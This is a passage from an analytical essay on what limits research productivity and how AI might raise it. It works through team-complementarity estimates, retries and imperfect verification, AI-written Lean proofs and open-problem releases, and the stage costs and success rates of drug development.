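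expected citations = team advantage × generalised mean of the members' indices

The exponent of the mean is θ. Because the same people write different articles with different colleagues, the researchers could estimate the indices, the team advantage and θ together by finding the values that best fit the citations each work received. Suppose a researcher with an index of 1 writes with one whose index is 4. If their joint articles do as well as those of two people with indices of 2.5, θ is 1, and the strong author fully makes up for the weak one. If the articles do only as well as those of two people with indices of 1.6, θ is −1.

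They estimated θ separately for hundreds of fields. According to Jones, it was below 0 in every field and close to −1, the value that gives the harmonic mean, in the median field.

Ahmadpoor and Jones also found a substantial advantage to working together, which shrinks as the members' indices become less alike. Suppose the team advantage is 2, an invented figure, so that two equally good authors get twice the citations together that either would get alone. If θ is −1, authors with indices of 1 and 4 can then expect 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 citations for every one the weaker author would get alone. The stronger author would get 4 alone, so only the weaker one gains citations per article from the team. With these values, a stronger author gains only if the partner's index is more than a third of their own.

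Consistent with this, teams in every field tended to form among people with similar citation records. Kremer's model also predicts such sorting, and *Watch out for the weakies!*, a 2019 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, presented the study as the O-ring model in scientific research. The estimates do not quite support that label. Kremer's model multiplies the authors' indices, so a 10% improvement in either one raises the result by 10%. In the harmonic mean of 1 and 4, a 10% improvement in the weaker author raises the result by 7.8%, and the same improvement in the stronger author raises it by 1.9%. The study found that a team's less-cited members predict its impact better than its more-cited ones, as θ below 0 implies. On this evidence, improving the weaker member by a given percentage helps a team more than improving the stronger one by as much.

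Jones's forecasts depend more on θ when AI is broad than when it is narrow. The table shows the ceiling his formula gives for several values of θ when machine productivity is unlimited.

| θ | AI does half of the non-labour tasks | All machines improve | Machines also take over 25% of human tasks | Machines also take over 90% of human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.73 | 3.4 | 8 | 3,375 |
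| −1 (about the median field) | 1.44 | 2.25 | 4 | 225 |
| −2 | 1.31 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 58 |
| minus infinity | 1.20 | 1.5 | 2 | 15 |

If AI improves only a sixth of research spending, the ceiling is between 1.2 and 1.7 for any θ from −0.5 to minus infinity, so the exact value hardly matters. If AI also does 90% of the human tasks, the ceiling ranges from 15 to more than 3,000 over the same range of θ. A rough guess at θ is therefore least useful for AI that could do most research tasks, which is the case of current interest.

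### What the team estimates can support

The study's individual index predicted the impact of articles and patents left out of the estimation better than existing measures did, and it better identified members of the US National Academy of Sciences. A formula that badly misdescribed how colleagues' contributions combine would be unlikely to perform this well.

Bonhomme (2021), in *Teams*, provides a later, independent check using smaller samples of economists and inventors. The method estimates each researcher's contribution by comparing their work across different teams. If one researcher publishes alone and then with a second, the solo work reveals the first researcher's contribution, and the joint work then reveals the second's. The second researcher's work with a third reveals the third's. The method cannot separate the contributions of two people who always publish together. Most researchers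 have few collaborations in the data, so the individual estimates are noisy, and Bonhomme corrects for the resulting bias. Unlike Ahmadpoor and Jones, Bonhomme explicitly allows for unobserved influences on a project besides its members, and still finds complementarity between highly productive people who work together, among both economists and inventors.

In both studies, what looks like complementarity may come from how researchers match projects to teams. Bonhomme has to assume that people do not choose their teams based on advance knowledge of which projects will turn out unusually well. But senior researchers may keep their most promising ideas for their strongest colleagues and give safer ones to students. Mixed teams would then get fewer citations than strong teams even if a weak member did not harm the work. The estimate of θ would be too low, and so would the ceilings that depend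 on it.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress. They measure attention, which depends on an author's reputation and the size of the field, and a wrong article can be widely cited. The formula assumes constant returns, so doubling the quality of both authors doubles the predicted citations. It cannot detect increasing returns like those in the O-ring model, even if they exist.

The largest gap is between how people combine and how stages of research combine. Jones notes that the study varies the people on a team and not the abilities of machines, but holds that "the same analytic principles apply". That requires each author to stand for a separate part of the work. In many teams, several authors share the design or the writing, and someone else can take over a weak author's part. Authors who correct each other's mistakes would also be closer substitutes than stages are. So θ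 could be −1 for people but lower for stages, because nobody's work can replace a missing experiment.

Jones's calculation also applies the estimate far outside the range of the data. Ahmadpoor and Jones compared more-cited and less-cited people, while the ceilings assume that a machine's productivity at a task grows without limit. A formula that fits ordinary differences between colleagues may not hold in that case. Applying an estimate based on citation indices to dollars is another large extrapolation. The estimate concerns how the contributions of a fixed set of people combine, while the ceiling of 2.25 also assumes that a laboratory can move its whole budget freely between tasks.

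### Measuring tasks directly

Jones proposes closing this gap with the tests that AI developers already use. PaperBench, published in 2025, tests whether AI systems can replicate 20 machine-learning papers and divides the work into 8,316 tasks that graders can mark separately. The best system at the time managed 21% of them. Researchers can use such a test to estimate the automation share by counting the tasks that AI does reliably and more cheaply than a person, and machine productivity by comparing solutions per dollar. To estimate θ, they would deliberately vary the quality of the work on some tasks and measure the effect on the whole replication.

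The automation share would then depend partly on θ. In a field where one mistake ruins the project, an AI that gets 98% of its tasks right may be useless without someone to find the other 2%. Jones expects such fields to add verification tasks, which people would have to do unless AI can check its own work reliably.

*Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?* (2026) does something close to this with teams of AI agents instead of people. In a simulated development project, every role first ran on the same language model, Qwen Plus. The experimenters then replaced one member at a time with a weaker agent and measured efficiency, productivity and the share of work the team completed. Weakening any member reduced how many projects the team finished. A weak engineer, the core role in this kind of project, did far more damage than a weak agent in another role, and could trap the team in endless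 rework.

The result supports giving stages different weights, which a formula with one index per person and no roles omits. It does not give a value for θ, because the experimenters weakened only one member at a time. Complementarity concerns the effect of changing two inputs together, so estimating θ requires teams with two weak members as well as teams with one. If weakening the engineer halves output and weakening a manager cuts it by a fifth, a product predicts that doing both leaves 40% of the original output. A θ below 0 predicts that more than 40% remains, because a weak manager reduces output by a smaller proportion when a weak engineer already limits it.

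Even with good data, the measured strength of a bottleneck can change with the definition of an input. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) found that computing power and researchers at AI companies looked like close substitutes under one specification and strong complements under another.

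## The view that retries and selection get round weak stages

Estimates of θ measure how a weak part affects a single piece of work, and researchers usually make more than one attempt. A mathematician may discard many failed proofs and publish the one that holds, and the failures do not make the theorem any worse. Kremer assumed that quantity cannot replace quality within a chain of production. But a team that can recognise its failures can discard them and run the whole chain again, so weak stages delay its results rather than prevent them.

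### What repeated attempts achieve

If each attempt succeeds with probability Q, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − Q)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − Q)^k

In the invented project, Q is 0.227, so ten attempts all fail with probability 0.773^10, or 0.076. A team that makes ten attempts therefore gets at least one sound result 92% of the time, even though no stage has improved.

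The yield rate has not improved either. Ten full attempts take 1,000 weeks, and the team still averages one sound result every 441 weeks. Repetition raises the yield rate only when something shortens each attempt. The average time per success is the time per attempt divided by Q, so cutting the time per attempt tenfold helps as much as raising Q tenfold. Perfecting every stage of the invented project would multiply Q by only 4.4. Reductions in the time per attempt have no such limit, which is why short attempts can make quality a soft constraint.

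Repeating single stages works better than repeating whole projects. Suppose the team checks each stage as it finishes and tries it up to three times. The chance of a good question rises from 0.5 to 0.875, the chance of a sound experiment rises from 0.7 to 0.973, and the chance of success at each of the other three stages rises above 0.99. The whole project then succeeds 84% of the time and takes 117 weeks on average. If the team instead tried the whole project up to three times, stopping at the first success, it would succeed 54% of the time and take 237 weeks on average.

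These figures assume that attempts at a project succeed or fail independently. If half of all projects address a question that the team's methods cannot answer, and Q is 0.454 in the other half, the average Q is still 0.227. But ten attempts then produce at least one success in only 50% of projects, and a thousand attempts would not raise that share above 50%.

### What checking costs

A team also has to check which attempt worked. If an attempt costs a and a check costs c, the average cost of a success is (a + c)/Q, and making attempts cheaper cannot bring it below c/Q.

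Suppose a researcher takes ten hours to write an analysis and one hour to check it, and half of the analyses are right. Each correct analysis then takes 11/0.5 = 22 hours on average. An AI system writes an analysis in a tenth of an hour, but only one in twenty is right, so each correct analysis takes 1.1/0.05 = 22 hours. Writing is 100 times faster, but the total time is unchanged, and checking now takes 20 of the 22 hours instead of two.

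Academic publishing may be in a similar position. *Flooded Zones Part 2* (2026), a blog post, argues that AI has made papers easier to write and submit, and that journals, whose review system was already overloaded, now receive far more submissions of lower quality. Reviewers then become the slow stage, and each extra submission lengthens their queue.

### Checks that make mistakes

Errors in checking do more damage than the cost of checking. Suppose ten of 1,000 attempts give sound results, and a check passes all ten but also passes 5% of the unsound results. The team then accepts about 50 unsound results along with the ten sound ones, so about five in six accepted results are wrong.

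Let f be the false-pass rate, the share of unsound results that a check lets through. If the check never rejects a sound result, the share of accepted results that are sound is

Q / (Q + (1 − Q) × f)

| Sound attempts (Q) | f = 10% | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.7% (the invented project) | 75% | 85% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 9% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

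The formula does not include the number of attempts. If a team keeps trying until something passes, the probability that the result is sound is the one in the table, whether the team needed three attempts or 3,000. Retries therefore replace the limit set by stage quality with one set by the check.

When attempts take less time and money, Q also tends to fall, because people try ideas that are less likely to work. A check with a false-pass rate of 5% is good enough for the invented project but nearly useless when only one attempt in 1,000 is sound. A second check can fix this if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Two such checks, each with a 5% false-pass rate, let through one unsound result in 400, which raises the sound share at Q = 1% from 17% to 80%. If both checks miss the same errors, the share stays at 17%.

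### One check for several steps

Checking less often saves people time. In the chains of AI steps that Demirer and colleagues describe, a person checks only the final result, so adding a step requires no extra check. Its only drawback is that it lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. The gain from AI therefore depends on which steps are adjacent as well as on how many steps AI can do.

They illustrate this with four steps. Two take a person 8 units of time each by hand, or 6 to prompt AI and check its work, and AI gets them right 70% of the time. The other two take 6 units each by hand, or 3.5 to prompt and check, but AI gets them right only 30% of the time. Taken individually, no step is worth giving to AI. Even for the steps AI is better at, the expected time with retries is 6/0.7, or about 8.6 units, slightly more than the 8 it takes by hand.

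If the two kinds of step alternate, the best plan uses no AI and takes 28 units. If the same steps are ordered so that the two easier ones are consecutive, AI can do both with one check. Those two steps then take 6/0.49, or 12.2 units, instead of 16, and the total falls to 24.2.

For longer workflows, they derive an index that approximates the cost of the best plan. When every check costs the same and no step is quicker to do by hand than to check, the order of the steps affects the index only through the sum of the products of neighbouring success rates, and a larger sum means a lower cost. For two steps with a success rate of 0.7 and two with a rate of 0.3, alternating them gives a sum of 3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.63, while putting steps with the same rate together gives 0.49 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.79.

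The gains can also jump. In another of their examples, AI of quality α succeeds at an easy step with probability α and at a hard one with probability α^11. Below α = 0.5, a person does both steps in 14 units of time. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does only the easy step, and the total falls slowly to 10.3. Above 0.92, AI does both steps with a single check, and the total falls to 4 as α reaches 1. The last 0.08 of improvement therefore saves more time than the previous 0.42. Gans and Goldfarb also predict jumps, but they attribute them to the time that automation frees for other tasks rather than to needing fewer checks.

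The evidence for the model comes from ordinary work. Demirer and colleagues combined lists of tasks in US occupations and business processes with records of which tasks people use AI for. AI does consecutive steps far more often than chance would predict. It is more likely to do a given kind of step when it also does the steps next to it, and when the steps that suit AI are scattered through a workflow, people use AI for fewer of them. Habit could explain part of this, since someone who has AI open for one task may use it for the next. The data also don't measure how much time anyone saved.

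Research projects probably differ a good deal in how their activities are grouped. An earlier version of the paper by Demirer and colleagues contrasts preparing a lecture, where reading, drafting slides and inventing examples come in one block, with tutoring, where the same activities alternate with a student's questions. Computational research resembles preparing a lecture. In the invented project, a 50-week experiment separates the question and design from the analysis and write-up, so AI could at best work in two blocks, with a check on each.

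### Strong links and weak links

Retries and selection also happen across a whole field, where many teams try and the field keeps what works. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni argues that science is a *strong-link problem*, in which overall success depends on the best results. In a *weak-link problem*, such as food safety, it depends on the worst results, since one bad batch can kill. On this view, wrong papers do little harm because later researchers forget them, and funders should worry less about preventing bad work than about missing great work.

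Selection changes which projects are worth starting. Suppose a safe method always gives a result worth 1, while a risky one gives a result worth 5 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The risky method is worth 0.5 on average. But if twenty teams use it and the field keeps the best result, that result is worth 4.4 on average, against 1 from twenty safe teams. If nobody could tell which results were good and the field picked one at random, that result would be worth 0.5 on average.

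*A model of strong link science and peer review*, a forum post that builds on Mastroianni's argument, draws impact as a curve that rises slowly with quality at first and then very steeply. It concludes that screening out the worst half of projects, as peer review tries to do, hardly raises the impact of the average project. This does not follow if the money from rejected projects goes to better ones. Screening then raises total impact by a larger proportion when a few projects account for most of it. If nine projects are worth 1 each and a tenth is worth 91, the total is 100. Perfect screening would leave five projects, one of them worth 91, and funding ten projects like those five would raise the total to 190. If the ten projects were instead worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, the same screening would raise the total only from 55 to 80.

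The post's better argument is that reviewers may reject risky projects, including some of the best. In the example, the whole gain disappears if reviewers reject the project worth 91 as often as they reject the others.

Mastroianni's view is compatible with O-ring production because his view describes fields and the O-ring model describes projects. A project that gets one essential stage wrong fails, however good its other stages are. If twenty teams with the invented project's stage qualities all work on the same problem, at least one gets a sound answer 99.4% of the time. The estimates of θ near −1 for research teams concern how authors combine within one article, so they are not evidence against the strong-link view of a field.

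A field can still have weak links. If all twenty teams rely on the same unsuitable mouse, they fail together and the extra teams add nothing. Bad results also do harm when people use them without checking. An engineer whose design depends on twenty published findings needs all of them to be right, and if each has a 90% chance of being right, all twenty will be right only 12% of the time. Doctors who base prescriptions on ordinary papers likewise depend on the quality of the average paper, because they cannot wait for the field to discard the wrong ones.

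### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

Retries should be most likely to get round weak stages in mathematics, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the company's Claude model wrote a complete Lean version in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

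If each of the 29,500 intermediate theorems in the chain were right with probability 0.999 and nobody checked them, the chance that all were right would be less than one in a trillion. But the agents could compile each statement and its proof separately, so an agent that made a mistake had to redo only that theorem.

Checks that take little effort also let many agents work at once. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later run in which 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours. A grader checked each proof that an agent submitted, and no researcher directed the work. The run used a third as much generated text as the first, and the finished proof was a seventh as long. But the agents started with a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, a list of 59 milestones and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. The question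 and much of the design were therefore right before they began, and the run tested only how well they could carry out a known plan. Coordination was harder than checking. Early attempts in the September project had failed because agents lost track of what the others had done.

Open problems are a harder test, because nobody knows in advance how to solve them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. A 9% success rate would be ruinous for a laboratory whose experiments take a year, but it was good enough here. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues convert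 very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the average cost per result, including failures, was between about $1,000 and $11,000.

The low success rate also meant that the checks had to catch some 3,600 failures. A false-pass rate of 5% would have put about 180 wrong results into the release. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, a false-pass rate of about 0.1%, and 14 others had needed repairs. Errors in long proofs can take more than four days to surface, so the true rate may be higher.

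Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, which leaves readers far less to check. One paper is a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The formal statement of that result takes nine lines. A reader who trusts Lean only has to check that those nine lines express the intended theorem, and can rely on the computer to check the proof.

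Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let a bogus proof pass as checked. An honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger such a bug, but a system that tries thousands of variations until one passes is more likely to. Proofs found through heavy use of retries therefore need a stricter check than proofs written by people.

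Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's release, or 21%. This does not support the idea that retries mainly find counterexamples, even though a single example that breaks a conjecture is often easy to test. The results also cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank highest. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI, or people with heavy help from it, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November with internal Claude models.

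Checking sometimes took only hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that on a Sunday in July 2026 AI resolved a problem that had been open since 1939, and mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning.

Some collections of problems are designed so that answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* list of open problems, for example, includes only problems for which a computer program can test any proposed answer. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly, but the number of possible grids has more than 100,000 digits. Success on such problems is good evidence about retries but poor evidence about research in general, where few questions have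 answers that a program can recognise.

Even in mathematics, checking a result shows whether it is correct but not how valuable it is. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. He expects that mathematicians would find uses once they understood the new ideas, and adds that people could also hand the work of understanding to AI. As long as people do this work, understanding is a stage that the release did not speed up, and the release added 372 papers to the backlog in one day.

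### Judgement, where checking is hard

No tool checks a choice of research problem the way Lean checks a proof. According to the forum post on strong-link science, judging a project's quality in advance is much easier than predicting its impact.

It is also hard to tell who judges well. Suppose a person or an AI system picks the better proposal in each of 100 pairs, and experts mark the picks. Luck alone typically moves the score by about five points, so 60% would be only modest evidence of skill. The experts' marks would also be opinions that are hard to check against results, since teams seldom carry out the proposals they reject.

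A weak judge gains little from having more proposals to choose from. Suppose AI writes eight proposals, one of them clearly the best, and a judge picks a winner through three knockout rounds. A judge who guesses will pick the best one 12.5% of the time. A judge who is right 60% of the time in each round will pick it 22% of the time, and one who is right 80% of the time will pick it 51% of the time. Real judges may do better when one proposal is far ahead, but if AI wrote proposals ten times faster, most of the gain would still go to people who can tell which ones are best.

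When no outside check exists, a team can compare several attempts. How much this helps depends on whether a model repeats its errors. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of questions correctly on a single try. It will answer 97% of them correctly three times in a row if it always fails on the same questions, but 91% if its errors are independent between tries.

Retries can remove errors that occur on some attempts but not others. If these errors were fully independent, asking three times and taking the majority answer would raise accuracy from 97% to 99.7% without any outside check. Voting cannot correct an error that a model makes every time, and a model with poor judgement about research may well repeat the same poor choice.

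## Evidence from drug development, where stage times and failure rates are both recorded

A clinical trial shows whether a compound works in people, which gives drug developers an outside check that judges of research proposals lack. But a trial takes years and costs millions of dollars, so a company cannot make thousands of attempts at a drug as an AI system can at a proof. The industry records how long each stage takes and how many compounds get through it, so a gain in speed can be compared with a gain in quality using real figures.

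### A formula that contains both models

Paul and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, summarised the work of a drug company in one expression:

productivity = (WIP × p(TS) × V) / (CT × C)

WIP (work in process) is the number of projects under way, V is the value of a successful drug, and C is the cost of a project. The probability of technical success, p(TS), is the product of the stage success rates, as in the O-ring model. The cycle time, CT, is the sum of the stage times, as in Amdahl's law. The ratio p(TS)/CT is therefore the yield rate of a team that finishes every project, and the other terms convert it to value per dollar for a whole company.

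They filled in the terms with data from 13 large companies and from Eli Lilly, the drug company where they worked. Kimmitt and Vieira (2020) list the times and success rates in *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D*. The last column of the table gives newer rates for the human trial stages from *Drug Development*, a report for the US health department by Sertkaya and Berger (2024).

| Stage | Months (2010) | Success rate (2010) | Projects entering per drug launched | Success rate (2024) |
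|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a compound that acts on the target | 12 | 80% | 24.3 | n/a |
| Turning it into a promising lead | 18 | 75% | 19.4 | n/a |
| Improving the lead | 24 | 85% | 14.6 | n/a |
| Preclinical tests, including in animals | 12 | 69% | 12.4 | n/a |
| Phase I: safety in a few dozen people | 18 | 54% | 8.6 | 60.2% |
| Phase II: signs of benefit in a few hundred patients | 30 | 34% | 4.6 | 35.9% |
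| Phase III: large trials | 30 | 70% | 1.6 | 65.5% |
| Review by the regulator | 18 | 91% | 1.1 | 88.3% |

The 2010 times add up to 162 months, or 13.5 years, and the success rates multiply to 4.1%, so a company starts about 24 projects for each drug it launches. On the 2024 rates, 12.5% of the compounds that enter Phase I reach the market. Other estimates in Kimmitt and Vieira's review range from about 6% to 26%, but in almost all of them Phase II has the lowest success rate of the three trial phases. Sertkaya and Berger took their rates from earlier published studies, so even the newest figures lag behind current practice.

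### Faster laboratories or better results in Phase II

If AI made the four stages before human trials instant, a successful drug would take 96 months instead of 162, a speedup of 1.69. If Phase II success instead rose by half, from 34% to 51%, a company would launch 1.5 times as many drugs from the same projects. In the formula, the gain in speed is larger.

That ranking depends on the stage times. Sertkaya and Berger put all the work before human trials at 31 months, about half the 2010 figure, and they allow for companies that start one trial phase before the previous one has ended. On their averages a drug takes about 117 months, so eliminating the work before human trials would speed up development by a factor of only 1.36.

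The benefit of faster early stages also depends on what the company does with the time it saves. A company that starts 24 projects a year launches about one drug a year, whether each project takes 13.5 years or eight. If the early stages took no time, each drug would reach patients 5.5 years sooner, but the company would launch more drugs per year only if it also started more projects. A higher Phase II success rate would give it 1.5 drugs a year from the same 24 starts.

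Speed looks even better after counting the time spent on failed projects. About two thirds of projects end before human trials, so the early stages take up 76% of all project-months. Making those stages instant would multiply launches per project-month by 4.2, compared with 1.47 for the improvement in Phase II. But a month of chemistry on one compound costs far less than a month of a Phase III trial, so project-months are a poor measure of what a company spends.

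Cost per approved drug is a better measure. Sertkaya and Berger estimate that a single compound costs $11.8 million before human trials, $7.1 million in Phase I, $89.3 million in Phase III and $2.6 million at review. Their total is $131.8 million, which leaves about $21 million for Phase II. Because most compounds fail, a company pays for many early stages for each success. Dividing each stage's cost by the chance that a compound entering that stage reaches the market, then adding the results, gives $454 million per approved drug. About 71% of that is spent on compounds that fail. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a 2026 review, estimates the share at about 75%.

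Money spent early also takes longest to earn a return. Adding 11% a year, the rate Sertkaya and Berger use, from the middle of each phase to approval brings the cost to about $819 million, compared with their figure of $845 million. The table shows how the two improvements change this reconstruction.

| Change | Cost per approved drug | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $819 million | |
| Work before human trials takes no time but costs the same | $772 million | 6% |
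| Phase II success rises by half, from 35.9% to 53.9% | $611 million | 25% |
| Work before human trials takes no time and costs nothing | $467 million | 43% |

Reducing failures in Phase II saves about four times as much money as making laboratory work instant. With fewer failures, the company needs fewer compounds at every earlier stage, whereas faster laboratory work saves only the return the company could have earned on money it would have spent anyway. If the early work takes 66 months, as in the 2010 data, the saving from instant laboratory work rises to 12%, still less than half the saving from fewer Phase II failures.

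The last row reverses the order because AI that did the early work for free would remove the cost of thousands of hours of chemistry and animal testing as well as the wait. This is the least reliable number in the table, because companies do not publish what they spend on each compound before trials. Sertkaya and Berger instead assumed that early work costs 44.6% as much as the trials, a ratio from a 2016 study based on confidential company data. The row also shows an extreme case, since animal tests will cost something no matter how good the software becomes.

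A similar calculation by Mahlich, Bartol and Dheban (2021), in *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis*, understates the value of quality at a late stage. They suppose that more flexible trial designs raise Phase III success from 62% to 80%, and find that the cost per drug falls by 14%, from $2.56 billion to $2.19 billion. But they reduce only the cost of trials and leave $1.1 billion of laboratory costs unchanged. A company that needs fewer compounds in Phase I also needs fewer from its laboratories, and if both costs are scaled down, the cost per drug falls by about 23%.

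### What a success rate measures

Multiplying the rates in the first table gives the overall rate by definition, so the result would be correct even if the O-ring model described drug development badly. The model also assumes that a company can improve one stage without making the others worse, and the trial records give some reason to doubt this.

A trial's success rate depends on both the compounds tested and how strict the trial is. Kimmitt and Vieira describe work by Arrowsmith, who found that Phase II success fell from 28% in 2006–07 to 18% in 2008–09 and was still below 20% in 2011–12. Phase III success improved over part of the same period. Arrowsmith and Miller suggested that companies were designing Phase II trials that let them stop weak drugs early and avoid expensive failures later, in which case the lower Phase II success rate was a sign of better work.

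One flexible design that Mahlich and colleagues discuss lets a company enlarge a trial midway if the drug's effect is smaller than expected. More drugs then pass, but the extra ones have smaller benefits. In Paul and colleagues' formula, the probability of success, p(TS), rises while the value of each drug, V, falls. Raising Phase II success by half therefore cuts the cost by 25% only if the gain comes from better compounds. A laxer Phase II would move the failures to Phase III.

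### Why a better test can beat more compounds

If the largest savings come from sending better compounds into trials, a company can look for such compounds in two ways. It can test more compounds in the laboratory, or use a laboratory test that better predicts what happens in people. Scannell and Bosley built their model to compare the two.

Each compound in the model has a score on a laboratory test and a score for how well it would do in people. Both scores follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is the test's *predictive validity*. At a correlation of 1, the test ranks compounds as patients' results would, and at 0 it ranks them at random. The company sends a compound to trials only if its laboratory score exceeds a cut-off. Testing more compounds allows a higher cut-off. For example, a company that tests 1,000 compounds for each one it sends to trials can take only the top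 thousandth.

Suppose one compound in 100 would work in people, which means scoring at least 2.33 standard deviations above average there. If a lab tests 1,000 compounds, the cut-off for the top one is about 3.09 standard deviations above average on the laboratory test. If laboratory scores and scores in people have a correlation of 0.4, a compound at that cut-off will on average score 0.4 × 3.09 = 1.24 in people, well short of 2.33. Testing 10,000 compounds raises the cut-off to 3.72 and the expected score in people to 1.49. Testing only 1,000 but raising the correlation to 0.5 does slightly better, at 1.55.

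Extra testing adds so little because scores get rarer quickly as they get higher, so ten times the work raises the cut-off by only 0.63 standard deviations. Much of a very high laboratory score also reflects quirks of the test that have nothing to do with patients. The next table gives the modelled chance that a compound sent to trials works in people.

| Correlation with results in people | 1,000 tested per compound chosen | 10,000 | 100,000 |
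|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 67% |

Between correlations of 0.4 and 0.6, an increase of 0.1 helps more than testing ten times as many compounds, and an increase of 0.2 helps more than testing 100 times as many. Scannell and Bosley suspect that most people in drug discovery would see a difference of 0.1 as small or lost in experimental noise, but that testing ten times as many compounds would impress everyone.

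Faster testing and a better test are complements. Testing 100 times as many compounds adds 32 percentage points when the correlation is 0.6 but less than one point when it is 0.1, so a company with a poor test gains almost nothing from faster testing until it finds a better one. A company with a good test gains a great deal from both improvements. A better test helps less when the existing one is already good and good compounds are extremely rare, because the company then has to test a huge number of compounds to find any.

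Several mediocre tests do not replace a good one either. In another of their examples, a tenth of all compounds would work in people, and each test passes a tenth of the compounds in the starting set. With a single test that has a 0.9 correlation with results in patients, the company tests 14 compounds for each good one it finds. With three tests whose correlations with results in patients and with each other are all 0.6, it tests 70, and the compounds it selects are still less likely to work. A second test can even lower the chance that a chosen compound works, if it correlates strongly with the first test but only weakly with results in patients.

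This may explain why cost per drug rose while testing became so much faster. Scannell and Bosley propose that when a test predicts human results well, it leads to effective drugs, and companies then move on to diseases where the tests are worse. In the middle of the twentieth century, researchers often tried compounds directly on patients. They tested few compounds, but their observations were close to what they wanted to know. Scannell and Bosley also link the rise in approvals from about 2012 to better tests for some cancers and rare diseases with simple genetic causes.

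The arithmetic is sound, but this explanation of the decline is a hypothesis. Nobody can measure the correlation precisely, because that would mean giving large numbers of compounds, including bad ones, to people. Scannell and Bosley accept that any estimate will be an educated guess. They also name other possible causes of the decline, including researchers' enthusiasm for tests on isolated molecules.

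### AI-designed drugs in trials

AI has so far sped up the laboratory stages for at least some drugs, and it seems to have made the molecules that enter trials safer. There is no good evidence yet that more of them work in patients.

The best-known example of AI speeding up drug development is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target protein and to design the molecule. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a 2026 review, the work from choosing the target to improving the lead compound took about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years. The same stages take 54 months in the 2010 data. Cutting them to 18 would shorten the whole process from 162 months to 126, a speedup of 1.29. The typical saving may be smaller, since this is one company's showcase project.

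The main count of trial results is a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues of drugs from more than 100 companies founded around AI. By the end of 2023, 24 of these drugs had completed Phase I, and 21 of them (87.5%) had succeeded. Ten had Phase II results, and four of those had succeeded. *Redefining drug discovery*, a review of AI in cancer treatment, gives the historical success rate for Phase I as 40 to 65%.

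The Phase I result is unlikely to be luck. If the true success rate were 65%, the top of that range, 21 or more of 24 drugs would succeed only about 1% of the time. But the drugs were not a random sample. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* notes that the count included vaccines and existing drugs that AI had matched to new diseases. An existing drug has largely passed its safety tests, so it should do well in Phase I whether or not AI chose it. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

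Phase II is harder to interpret because ten drugs are too few to distinguish a large improvement from none. At the usual success rate of 35.9%, four or more successes would occur about half the time, so the result is what one would expect if AI had changed nothing. But if AI had raised the true rate by half, to 53.9%, four or fewer successes would still occur 29% of the time.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the split between Phase I and Phase II to what each phase tests. AI is good at designing well-behaved molecules, which is mostly what Phase I checks for, but that does not help in Phase II if the chosen protein has little to do with the disease. Kimmitt and Vieira cite a count of Phase II and III failures in 2013–15 that attributed 52% to lack of efficacy and 24% to safety.

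If the Phase I advantage proved real and lasting, it would still lower the cost of drug development. Raising Phase I success from 60.2% to 87.5%, with everything else unchanged, would cut the cost per approved drug by about 18% in the reconstruction above, because each approval would need fewer compounds from the laboratory.

Results for individual drugs have been mixed. In rentosertib's Phase IIa trial, with 71 patients at 21 sites in China, the drug was well tolerated and lung function improved more at higher doses. A trial of that size can show promise but can't settle whether a drug works. Development of DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder from Exscientia and Sumitomo, stopped after Phase I although the drug looked safe. *AI in Drug Discovery*, another 2026 review, lists further setbacks, including limited efficacy for Recursion's REC-994. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule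 Drug Discovery* concludes that AI-discovered drugs move through trials at about the same rates as others, and that the main benefit may be speed before trials begin.

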